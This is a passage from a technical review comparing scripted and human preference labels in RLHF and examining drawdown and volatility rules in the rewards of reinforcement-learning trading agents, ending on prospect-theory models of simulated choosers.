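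The second comparison comes from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Their method, DPPO, learns to predict preferences between clips, then trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips, without using a reward model. They compared DPPO against Preference Transformer combined with either IQL or CQL, two standard algorithms for learning from recordings.

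With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version performed much as they had with human labels, while the CQL version did far worse. The order of the methods did not change, since the CQL version was already the weakest with human labels, averaging 62 on the running, hopping and walking robots, against 68 for the IQL version and 79 for DPPO. But the scripted labels made its disadvantage look larger. The simpler reward models, in contrast, did better with scripted labels than with human ones. A researcher therefore can't correct for scripted labels by subtracting a fixed amount from every method's score.

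An and colleagues left the maze out of their tests because of a fault in its software. The recordings are based on a new random goal for every attempt, but the program always tests the agent on the same one. When they corrected this, the score of one algorithm trained on the true reward fell from 62 to 1.5 on one version of the maze. The fault doesn't affect the examples of what people noticed in the clips, but it makes the scores of agents trained on the maze hard to interpret.

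Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found that carefully hand-written rewards for stunt flying with a small drone matched people's judgements only 60.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50% if there were no ties. Small differences in timing and smoothness separate a graceful manoeuvre from a jerky one, and these are hard to put into a formula.

Merk and colleagues report that their method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. This is good evidence that the method recovers a reward from comparisons, but weaker evidence that people would prefer how the drone flies, because performance was measured with the hand-written reward, which people often disagreed with. The method also taught a real 220-gram drone to fly a vertical figure of eight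 from preference feedback alone.

### Looking past the end of the clip

Random mistakes can't explain why people consistently prefer the robot heading the right way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes three quantities that a person might be judging.

The usual assumption is that people compare partial return, the total reward collected within the clip:

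$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t.$$

B-Pref's scripted teachers all start from this kind of total.

Another possibility is that people judge the quality of the decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward the agent could expect from situation $s$ onwards if it played perfectly, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity if it first took action $a$. The difference is what the action gave up, and regret adds these losses over the clip:

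$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

People may also judge by the expected outcome, counting both the reward in the clip and how good a position the agent has reached:

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}}).$$

Any of these can replace the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sign reversed for regret because less of it is better.

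The delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used shows the difference. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so perfect play would score 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip, it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the goal.

| | Away, with two coins | Towards the goal |
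|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Change in expected return | −1 + 42 − 45 = −4 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

A judge who compares the routes by partial return prefers the detour with probability 88%, while one who compares them by regret prefers the direct route with probability 98%. The people labelling the maze resembled the second judge, in that they cared about where the robot was heading as well as where it was.

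In this example, regret is the change in expected return with the sign reversed, as it always is when actions have predictable results. The two can differ when chance affects the results. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, their expected return has risen enormously, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

In 2022 Knox and colleagues compared these models with real choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the regret model fitted people's preferences better than partial return did, and that rewards learned with it more closely matched what people wanted. The tasks involved no chance, so the result doesn't show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes.

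Partial return remains popular because it is much easier to use than regret. To compute regret, the algorithm has to work out what the best possible behaviour would achieve under the reward it is still learning, and do so again each time that reward changes. A script that knows the true reward would need to do this only once, but it would still have to solve the task before it could label any pairs by regret.

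### What people believe the agent can do

Regret is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly once the clip ends, which is an odd assumption about a robot that is still learning. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people have a particular agent in mind and judge each action by how well that agent would carry on from there. Their version of the regret formula replaces the values of perfect play with those of the policy that the judge imagines.

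Their example is a car that can reach its destination by a short route along the edge of a cliff or by a long, safe one. A judge who believes the car drives perfectly should prefer the short route. If the car trained on that preference turns out to be slightly unreliable, it may drive off the cliff.

To test whether beliefs influence labels, Dandekar and colleagues showed people pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Each of the 15 pairs had a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after attention checks and some random removals to make the groups equal in size.

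The group that saw the crashes leaned more towards cautious driving than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study therefore supports the idea that beliefs affect labels, but it doesn't show how much they affect ordinary labelling.

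Dandekar and colleagues also wrote a script to label clips of an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. The agent made a random move some fraction of the time, and the script's labels depended on an assumed value for that fraction, which could be adjusted. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels that assumed no random moves led to an average score of −8.45, and labels that assumed the correct fraction led to −7.36. When the agent never moved at random, labels with the correct assumption led to a score of 7.92, while labels that assumed random moves half the time led to 3.47. The correct assumption gave the best score at three of the four fractions they tried. The exception was 10%, where assuming no random moves gave a better score.

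The practical advice is to show labellers the agent's current behaviour before asking them to judge it. Crowd and scripted labels may diverge during training partly because people who see a robot improve can change their minds about what it can do, while an ordinary script applies the same formula throughout.

### Teaching people to answer like the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer to fit an algorithm's model of human choice, where researchers would normally change a model that was wrong. They first taught all participants the rules and rewards of the delivery game, so that what counted as a good result was fixed. They then tried to move some participants' labels towards partial return and others' towards regret, and compared each group with a control group.

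| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return | Closer to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to compute it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

The display was a proof of concept, since a designer who could compute the number would not need human labels. The other changes can be used in practice. The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

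Rewards learned from the adjusted labels usually produced near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's labels. The exception was the group taught to compute partial return, whose labels fitted the partial-return model better but led to a worse learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the model itself, since labels that fit it may still not determine the reward well enough.

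Rewording the question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") moved people significantly towards regret instead.

Training people to label by regret did not carry over to a new game, probably because the participants found the calculation tiring and their labels were already close to regret without any training. In that experiment, the control group's labels fitted regret better than the labels of people trained in partial return fitted partial return. This supports Knox and colleagues' finding, though each group had only ten people.

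These experiments make it harder to compare people with scripts, because an agreement rate depends partly on what the people were told. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors instructions that closely followed the reward, which already brought their answers closer to the script's. Different wording might have lowered the agreement even if the contractors wanted the same thing from the robot.

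### Whether people would give the same answer twice

The comparisons so far treat human labels as the standard that scripted labels approximate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that standard in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

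The evidence comes from ratings of chatbots, so it doesn't transfer directly to clips of robots. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, where people rated how harmful requests were, someone gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

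Those are extreme cases. For the second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of similar pairs received ratings at least 15 points apart from the same person. This overstates inconsistency, because it includes pairs in which one request really was more harmful. Among the 281 comparisons of requests with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in about 29% and by more than 30 in 17%.

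Leaving out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the errors did not cancel out. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting different people.

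The filtered verdicts may not be right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the rating scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models. Metcalf and colleagues' experience with high-agreement labels is a reason for caution, although they selected pairs on which different people agreed, and a consistent person can still disagree with everyone else. Consistency checks also miss people who consistently apply a different meaning of a word such as "helpful".

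In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems with crowd labels for robots, where people contradict one another about the same pair of clips and one person may label it differently at another time. They train four reward models together and mix their scores differently for each clip, so that conflicting standards are not forced into a single average. Their method had the best average result in all three groups of tasks they tested, though not the best result on every task.

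This limits how well any script could match people. Suppose someone gives their considered answer to a pair of clips 85% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. They would give the same answer on a second viewing only about 75% of the time, and a script that always gave their considered answer would match only 85% of their labels. Taking the majority of 50 votes, as Metcalf and colleagues did, removes most of these slips. But when the crowd is almost evenly divided, as it often was in the first round, a few votes decide the majority, and some of the disagreement with the script may be due to chance.

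## Drawdown limits and volatility aversion as rules for trading agents

Scripted labels for a walking robot start from a reward that comes with the task. Trading also has an obvious reward, profit, but few investors judge an account by profit alone. Someone who watches their savings fall by a third may sell before the recovery, or never want to go through it again. Designers of trading agents therefore add rules about risk, such as a penalty for erratic returns or a limit on losses. These rules replace an investor's judgement with a formula, and the designer has to choose its numbers.

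### Volatility, the Sharpe ratio and drawdown

Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, give the standard formulas. Let $V_t$ be a portfolio's value at the end of day $t$ and $R_t = V_t/V_{t-1} - 1$ its return on that day. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns over $T$ days:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(R_1-\bar R)^2+(R_2-\bar R)^2+\cdots+(R_T-\bar R)^2}{T-1}},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average return. Volatility measures how widely returns scatter around their average, so a sudden gain can raise it as much as a sudden loss. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return, minus the return $R_f$ on a safe asset, by the volatility:

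$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\bar R - R_f}{\sigma}.$$

Drawdown measures how far the portfolio has fallen from its highest value so far. With the running peak $M_t = \max_{0\le s\le t} V_s$, the drawdown on day $t$ and the maximum drawdown over the whole period are

$$D_t = \frac{M_t - V_t}{M_t}, \qquad \text{MDD} = \max_{0\le t\le T} D_t.$$

Unlike volatility and the Sharpe ratio, drawdown depends on the order of returns. Suppose a portfolio starts at 100 and has returns of −10%, −10% and +15%. It goes to 90, 81 and 93.15, with a maximum drawdown of 19%. If the gain comes between the two losses, the portfolio goes to 90, 103.5 and 93.15, and its maximum drawdown is 10%. The final value, the volatility and the Sharpe ratio are the same in both cases.

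### One pair of portfolios, several labels

Portfolio A goes from 100 to 120, 90 and then 115. Portfolio B goes from 100 to 104, 107 and then 110.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 15% | 10% |
| Volatility | 28.5% | 0.7% |
| Sharpe ratio, with a safe return of zero | 0.27 | 4.8 |
| Maximum drawdown | 25% | 0% |

Suppose a program compares two trading records, A and B, and labels one as better. If it ranks them by final return, it chooses A. If it applies a 20% drawdown limit, it chooses B, because A fell by a quarter, from 120 to 90. It also chooses B if it ranks them by Sharpe ratio.

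A designer can instead put a price on drawdown and score each portfolio by

$$\text{score} = \text{final return} - \lambda \times \text{MDD}.$$

A then scores 0.15 − 0.25λ and B scores 0.10, so they tie at λ = 0.2. A scores higher at λ = 0.1 (0.125 to 0.10), and B scores higher at λ = 0.3 (0.10 to 0.075).

The constant λ is the number of percentage points of return that an investor would give up to avoid one percentage point of drawdown. An investor's choice between A and B shows only whether their λ is above or below 0.2, assuming the formula describes them at all. Choices between pairs with different tipping points would narrow the range.

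A scripted teacher can use any of these rules to label the better of two trading records, and the labels can train a reward model or train the agent directly through direct preference optimization. The designer can also skip the labels and reward the agent with its score under the rule, which preserves how much one record outscores another.

If the teacher draws its labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, the units matter, as they did for B-Pref's noisy teacher. When A leads by 5 percentage points, the teacher chooses A 51% of the time if the lead is written as 0.05, and 99% of the time if it is written as 5. It is therefore simpler for a designer who already has a scoring formula to use it directly as the reward, and most trading systems do this.

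### Limits, penalties and ranked lists

A hard drawdown limit allows no trade-off between return and loss. Suppose portfolio C doubles in value but falls by 21% along the way. Under a 20% limit, C ranks below B despite its much higher return. Under a penalty with λ = 1, C ranks above B, scoring 0.79 to B's 0.10. Few investors would want the limit applied so literally, but a penalty has the opposite weakness, because a high enough return can outweigh any loss short of ruin.

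A limit alone also cannot rank two portfolios that both stay within it or both exceed it. A ranked list of criteria can, by comparing portfolios on the most important criterion first and using the next one only to break a tie. If the list puts a 30% drawdown limit first and final return second, A beats B because both are within the limit and A earned more. If the limit is 20%, B wins regardless of returns because only B is within it.

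A designer can imitate a ranked list with a penalty so large that no possible return outweighs it. An agent may then learn to hold cash, which is the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

A limit on the size of a holding is easier to enforce than a drawdown limit, because software can block an order that would exceed it but can't stop the market from falling. A drawdown limit can trigger a sale only after much of the loss has happened, and if prices drop sharply overnight, the loss may already be well past the limit.

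### Learning from comparisons of trades

Xu, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trade with Preferences*, trained an agent on preference labels, which is unusual in trading. Their task was execution, meaning how to buy or sell a large order over a day without moving the price too much. Brokers commonly use one of four fixed strategies:

- split the order evenly over the day;
- follow the market's volume;
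- trade early, before the price can move away;
- adjust the pace to the volume as it changes in real time.

Brokers often switch between these strategies by hand as conditions change. Xu and colleagues first adapted each strategy with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation. They then combined the four into a mixture whose proportions depend on the state of the market.

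The preference labels came next, each marking the better of two complete executions in a simulated market by either a quality or a speed criterion. MoE-DPO, a version of direct preference optimization for mixtures, then used the labels to tune the agent. For each pair, it estimates how far each of the four strategies accounts for the preference, then updates the strategies and their proportions accordingly.

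In 100 new simulated runs, the agent trained on quality labels made the highest profits at the lowest cost, ahead of the four separate strategies and the untuned mixture. It kept this lead as the simulated market became more volatile. The agent trained on speed labels finished its orders sooner but made less profit.

Changing the labelling criterion therefore changed the agent in the intended direction. Xu and colleagues present the method as a way to capture brokers' preferences that are hard to write as a reward, but fixed criteria for quality and speed are fairly easy to write that way. A harder case would be a broker who weighs speed against cost differently when nervous and can't say exactly how. The reported tests measure profit, cost and speed in a simulator and don't check the results against real brokers' choices.

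### Why drawdown is hard to learn step by step

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the agent's action and the next state. A drawdown penalty breaks this assumption if the state contains only prices and holdings, because drawdown also depends on the portfolio's past peak. Suppose two portfolios are both worth 100 today, but one has never been worth more and the other once reached 120. If both fall to 95, the drawdown is 5% for the first and 21% for the second. An agent that observes only the current value would receive very different penalties for the same observed loss.

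The remedy is to include the running peak or the current drawdown in the state, as *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) does. Its agent's state contains nine market measurements and four facts about the agent's portfolio: the share held in cash, the current position, the profit since the start and the current drawdown.

Short clips create the same problem for preference labels. A clip of only portfolio A's last two values, 90 and 115, shows a 28% gain and no drawdown. A judge who sees only that clip would miss the worst part of A's history, and so would a reward model that scores each step separately and adds up the scores.

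Maximum drawdown is a single number for the whole period, so the designer also has to decide how to spread a penalty over time. A penalty on each day's drawdown adds up for as long as the portfolio stays below its peak. If the portfolio falls 5% and stays there for ten days, the penalties total 50%. With a penalty on increases in drawdown, the same fall adds only 5%, but ten separate falls of 5%, each followed by a full recovery, add 50%. The maximum drawdown is 5% whether the portfolio falls once or ten times, so an agent trained on either penalty is optimizing for something slightly different from a low maximum drawdown.

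The delay between a decision and its penalty also makes learning harder. A large drawdown may result from a purchase near the peak, weeks before most of the penalty arrives, and the learning algorithm has to trace the penalty back to that purchase.

### Four measures in one reward

Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, avoid the running peak by using a different measure of loss. Their reward is a weighted sum of four measures:

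$$\text{reward} = w_1 G - w_2 L + w_3 E + w_4 Y.$$

$G$ is the annualized return. $E$ is the average lead over a benchmark, divided by the portfolio's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market. $Y$, the Treynor ratio, is the annualized return above the safe rate, also divided by beta. The risk penalty $L$ is the downside deviation:

$$L = \sqrt{\frac{\ell_1^2+\ell_2^2+\cdots+\ell_T^2}{T}},$$

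where $\ell_t$ is the percentage loss on day $t$, written as a fraction, or zero if the portfolio did not fall that day.

Downside deviation excludes gains, so it doesn't penalize the agent for a sudden rise in value. Like volatility, it doesn't depend on the order of returns, so it is the same for a long run of losses as for those losses scattered among gains.

The four weights are meant to represent an investor's preferences. Srivastava and colleagues set them by grid search, training an agent for each of many combinations and comparing the results on historical prices. This can identify weights that would have worked well in a past market, but not how much loss a particular investor would tolerate.

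The weights are also hard to interpret as preferences. Return enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the Treynor ratio. Return is also measured yearly and downside deviation daily, so with equal weights, a 20% annual return counts twenty times as much as a 1% daily downside deviation. Srivastava and colleagues mention that a user may rescale the terms, but without rescaling, an investor who asked for "equal weight on risk and return" would get an agent that mostly pursued return.

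On Nvidia shares, the agent's profit peaked at 42% and its largest drawdown was 8%. Rival strategies from a commercial trading platform peaked at 38%, with drawdowns of up to 15%. On Costco, a less volatile share, the agent's profit peaked at 22% and the rivals' at 20%. Peak profit can overstate the performance of a strategy that later lost its gains. The comparison doesn't include the same agent trained on return alone, so it doesn't show whether the extra terms accounted for the difference.

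### A squared penalty and a missing peak

Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, mainly study whether a language model's ratings of news stories help a trading agent. The reward for their main agent includes a penalty on the square of the current drawdown:

$$r_t = \frac{V_t - V_{t-1}}{V_0}\times 10^{-4} - 0.1\,D_t^2.$$

The penalty grows with the square of the drawdown, so a 20% drawdown is penalized four times as heavily as a 10% one. This is meant to tolerate small dips but push the agent harder to reduce its holdings as the loss deepens.

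The agent traded 30 large technology and other Nasdaq shares from 2019 to 2023. It returned 190%, with a maximum drawdown of 42.5%. A passive portfolio that bought equal amounts of the same shares and held them returned 244%, with a maximum drawdown of 36.7%. The agent also did worse in both of the period's sharp falls. In March and April 2020 it lost 9.8% while the passive portfolio gained 2.5%, and in 2022 it lost 39% while the passive portfolio lost 29%.

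Part of the explanation may be that the penalties depended on the running peak, which the agent could not observe. The agent's state consists of 421 numbers covering cash, prices, holdings, technical indicators and the news ratings, but includes neither the peak nor the current drawdown.

The size of the penalty is also puzzling. Under the published formula, a day's gain of 1% of the starting value adds 0.000001 to the reward, while a day spent 10% below the peak subtracts 0.001, a thousand times as much. An agent that maximised this reward would hold almost no shares. Either training fell far short of the maximum, or the program scaled the two terms differently from the formula.

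The main comparisons vary the news ratings and the learning algorithm but keep the penalty, so they don't show what the agent would have done without it. Yerra and Allam use the agent to study how the choice of learning algorithm affects results, and they report that it trailed the passive portfolio.

### PPO-HRAP

Duong and Huynh penalise only increases in drawdown, so that the agent does not keep paying for an old loss. Their agent divides its money between cash and a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and it can also bet against the fund. Its reward is

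$$r_t = \log\frac{V_{t+1}}{V_t} - \lambda_t \max(D_t - D_{t-1},0) - 0.02\,(w_t - w_t^\star)^2 - 0.0015\,|w_t - w_{t-1}|.$$

Here $w_t$ is the share of the portfolio in the fund and $w_t^\star$ is a target set by a fixed rule. The last two terms discourage departures from the target and frequent trading. The price of drawdown, $\lambda_t$, rises and falls with the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility:

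$$\lambda_t = \max\{0,\; 0.05\,(1+0.5\,z_t)\},$$

where $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the VIX is above its average for the past year, limited to between −3 and 3. In normal conditions $\lambda_t$ is 0.05. It reaches 0.125 in the most stressed markets and zero when the VIX is at least two standard deviations below average.

This penalty is mild. In normal conditions, a loss that deepens the drawdown by one percentage point lowers the return term by about 0.01, and the penalty subtracts another 0.0005, so the agent's reward falls about 5% more than it would without the penalty.

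The fixed rule probably matters more. It uses recent price trends and the VIX to set a target position, which ranges from 100% in the fund when prices are rising calmly to a bet against the fund worth 80% of the portfolio in a crisis. The system's actual position is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the rule's target and 40% on the agent's choice.

Duong and Huynh trained on data from 2010 to 2017, chose settings using 2018 and 2019, and tested on 2020 to 2022. These results are for the S&P 500 fund, and each learned policy's results are averaged over five training runs. PPO and SAC are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

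| | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 17.6% | 34.1% |
| PPO, profit only | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| PPO, penalty on each day's drawdown | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| SAC, profit only | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| PPO-HRAP | 27.3% | 18.8% |

The plain drawdown penalty cut the average return by two thirds and did not reduce the drawdown. The smallest drawdown came from an agent whose reward did not include risk. PPO-HRAP earned the most and had roughly half the drawdown of buying and holding, but a fixed rule determined most of each position, so it is hard to tell from this result how much PPO-HRAP's drawdown penalty contributed.

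Results differed in a separate main run, where the plain penalty produced the smallest drawdown of any method, 9.5%, and SAC matched buying and holding exactly, with a drawdown of 34.1%. The random seed of that run is listed among the five in the table, but five drawdowns that average 4.7% can't include one of 34.1%, so something else must have differed between the two experiments. A single backtest is a poor basis for judging a drawdown penalty.

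### A penalty that led to more risk

An older experiment shows how a penalty for losses can make an agent take more risk. In *Causal Inference on Investment Constraints and Non-stationarity in Dynamic Portfolio Optimization*, Nakayama and Sawaki (2023) trained agents to move money between US shares and US government bonds. Each year started with half the portfolio in each, and the agent could shift 10% of it per day. A signal that was right 60% of the time predicted which asset would do better over the next five days. The basic reward compared the portfolio's Sharpe ratio with that of the best fixed mix for the year, chosen in hindsight.

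They then added penalties for what they call drawdown, apparently measured from the start of the year instead of from the running peak. One version subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the loss exceeded 5%. This made the agent more cautious before it crossed the threshold. In the first three quarters, when the signal favoured shares, it chose them 15, 3 and 18 percentage points less often than an agent with no penalty.

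Another version subtracted 1 for a loss above 5% and 2 for a loss above 10%. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often this agent favoured shares once its loss had passed 10% than an agent with no penalty did.

| Quarter | Signal favours shares | Signal favours bonds |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | +16 |
| Second | +9 | +16 |
| Third | −6 | 0 |
| Fourth | +11 | +16 |

Nakayama and Sawaki explain that the agent needed a large price movement to escape the penalty, and shares move more than bonds. Buying shares is sensible because the penalty is no higher for a loss of 16% than for one of 12%. Suppose the loss stands at 12%. If the agent holds bonds and the loss stays there, the penalty is 2. If it buys shares and has an even chance of a loss of 8% or 16%, the penalty is 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5. The shares reduce the expected penalty even though they offer no expected gain.

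People also tend to gamble when they are behind, as prospect theory describes, but this agent did so only because its designers had stopped raising the penalty at 10%. A squared penalty like Yerra and Allam's removes this incentive. The square of a 20% drawdown is 0.04, while an even chance of 10% or 30% gives an average square of 0.05, so the gamble raises the expected penalty.

Bonuses can have a similar effect. Nakayama and Sawaki rewarded another agent for being up at least 5% on the year. When it had not reached that target by the last quarter, it chose shares 14 to 21 points more often than the agent without a bonus. An agent with both the bonus and the one-step loss penalty chose shares 30 to 39 points more often when it had triggered neither.

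The experiment tested the agents on the same years they were trained on and reports no margins of error, so the individual percentages deserve little weight. It is better evidence of what the rewards encourage than of how such a portfolio would perform. An investor who asked for a loss limit for fear of large losses would probably be dismayed that the agent buys more shares after losing 10%.

### Hard rules and a client's preferences

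In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ranked list of written rules as instructions, without training the models on them. The models traded cryptocurrencies and US shares with pretend money at live prices for 30 days in April and May 2026.

The system's hard rules come first. Total positions may not exceed five times the account's own money, and no single order may exceed 20% of the account's value. If the account falls more than 5% below its value at the previous close, trading stops for the rest of the session. This daily loss limit resets at each close, so an account could lose 4% a day for a week without triggering it. The client's hard rules come next and include a limit of 15% on any one asset.

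Below these are six preferences of the client, which the agent may set aside for a good reason:

- do not reverse a trade within an hour;
- keep 5% to 15% of the account in cash;
- keep 30% to 70% of holdings in certain cryptocurrencies, with Ether and Solana as the examples;
- spread any change larger than 10% of the account over several decisions;
- avoid trades smaller than 10% of the account;
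- do not sit still for two or more decisions in a row.

These preferences can conflict. An agent changing a position by 15% of the account should split the change, but two equal parts would each be below the minimum trade size. Under the instructions, profit also takes priority over the preferences when they clash, so in effect the hard rules come first, then profit, then the client's preferences.

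A program checked every decision against the hard rules. The share of decision rounds that satisfied all of them ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most violations involved the 15% limit on a single asset. The models usually took this limit into account but made mistakes when adding up existing holdings, new orders and price changes. Qwen3-Max often treated 15% as a target, which left no margin if the asset's price rose.

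GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned returns of about 5.7% to 5.8%, but GPT-5.4 passed the hard rules in 68% of rounds and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 88%. A scripted teacher that scored only final return would have rated the two as practically equal.

Zhao and colleagues calculate an overall score by multiplying the pass rate for the hard rules by the average share of preferences satisfied. The hard rules are supposed to be non-negotiable, but multiplying makes breaking one more like a penalty that satisfying more preferences can offset. An agent that never breaks a hard rule and satisfies 75% of the preferences scores 0.75, while one that breaks a hard rule in a fifth of its rounds but satisfies every preference scores 0.80. A ranking that put hard rules strictly ahead of preferences would place the first agent higher.

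This experiment uses a written policy in place of a client, and no real client checked the policy or judged the resulting trades. The results show how reliably language models follow such a policy, but not whether the policy describes what anyone wants.

### A target based on 19 people

Srivastava and colleagues, Yerra and Allam, Duong and Huynh, and Nakayama and Sawaki also did not check their reward designs against real investors. All four groups evaluated their agents on past prices. Li and colleagues, by contrast, measured how people traded and used the results as a reference.

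Nineteen students and faculty members at Harvard took part in a trading simulation with Apple, Google and Nvidia shares from the first quarter of 2024. On each trading day, participants saw price history, company finances, market indicators, news and social media sentiment, in that order. They decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and chose a trade size of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

Li and colleagues plotted the participants' average maximum drawdown, $\mu_D$, against their average return, $\mu_R$, and drew an ellipse around that point. An agent with maximum drawdown $x$ and return $y$ falls inside this "human-aligned preference region" if

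$$\left(\frac{x-\mu_D}{s_D}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y-\mu_R}{s_R}\right)^2 \le c,$$

where $s_D$ and $s_R$ are standard errors across the three shares and $c$ sets the size of the ellipse. The people ended up with moderate returns and moderate drawdowns. Large language models that invested everything earned about 30% on average, with drawdowns of about 12%. The smallest models earned less than 4%, with drawdowns below 2.5%.

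Li and colleagues' system, TrustTrade, has several language models gather information independently and gives more weight to claims on which they agree. This filtering raised the average return from roughly 10% to 26% and the drawdown from about 3% to 8%. Adding a memory of past trades and their results then reduced the drawdown but also lowered the return somewhat, bringing both closer to those of human traders.

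The region describes how the participants' portfolios performed, which may be quite different from what they wanted. Someone who earned 8% may have hoped for 30% and chosen badly. Distance from the centre is also a strange measure of preference, because better results increase it just as worse ones do. Suppose the human averages were a 5% drawdown and a 10% return, with standard errors of 1 and 2 points. An agent with the same drawdown and a 20% return would have a distance score of 25. An agent with a 6% drawdown and an 8% return would score 2 and count as much better aligned, despite its larger drawdown and lower return.

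The width of the ellipse has a similar problem. It reflects how results differed between three technology shares, but a measure of investors' preferences should reflect how people differ. Averaging across participants hides the differences between cautious and bold ones. The participants also traded in a simulation of a past period, and some may have remembered how well Nvidia did in early 2024.

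This is still the closest any of these trading systems comes to a check against people, and the participants' data could support a better one. Li and colleagues recorded each person's actions, confidence and reasons at every stage, so they could test whether a given drawdown penalty predicts when a particular person sells. They could also show participants the value of each agent's portfolio over time, as in the example of A and B, and ask which portfolio they would rather have owned.

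## Simulated choosers who fear losses and overweight rare events

The drawdown rules for trading agents apply to past results, but an agent usually has to act before it knows the outcome. People differ in how much a small chance of disaster bothers them, so two people who agree on how bad a collision would be may still disagree about whether a robot should squeeze past a pedestrian. A simulated chooser therefore needs a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a score for each outcome.

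### One gamble, three choosers

The simplest rule is expected utility, which multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and sums the products. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed to describe the choices people make in experiments, changes how that calculation treats both utilities and probabilities. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both rules to simulate people who judge a robot.

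Prospect theory first counts each outcome $x$ as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and gives it the value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\eta} & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

Exponents below 1 mean that each extra point matters less than the one before. The constant $\lambda$ is loss aversion, and above 1 it makes losses count for more than gains. The theory then replaces each probability $p$ with a weight. Tung and colleagues use the curve

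$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}},$$

with a constant $\gamma$ for gains and another, $\delta$, in its place for losses. When the constant is below 1, rare events get more weight than their probability and near-certain ones get less.

Suppose a chooser can take a sure gain of 5 points or a gamble with a 99% chance of +10 and a 1% chance of −100. The table compares an expected-utility chooser with two prospect-theory choosers. The standard one uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates (exponents of 0.88, $\lambda$ = 2.25, $\gamma$ = 0.61 and $\delta$ = 0.69). The strong one uses exponents of 0.80, $\lambda$ = 3 and $\gamma$ = $\delta$ = 0.50.

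| | Expected utility | Standard | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of +10 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Value of −100 | −100 | −129.5 | −119.4 |
| Weight on the gain | 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.905 |
| Weight on the loss | 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.117 |
| Gamble | 8.9 | −0.2 | −8.3 |
| Sure +5 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Choice | Gamble | Sure gain | Sure gain |

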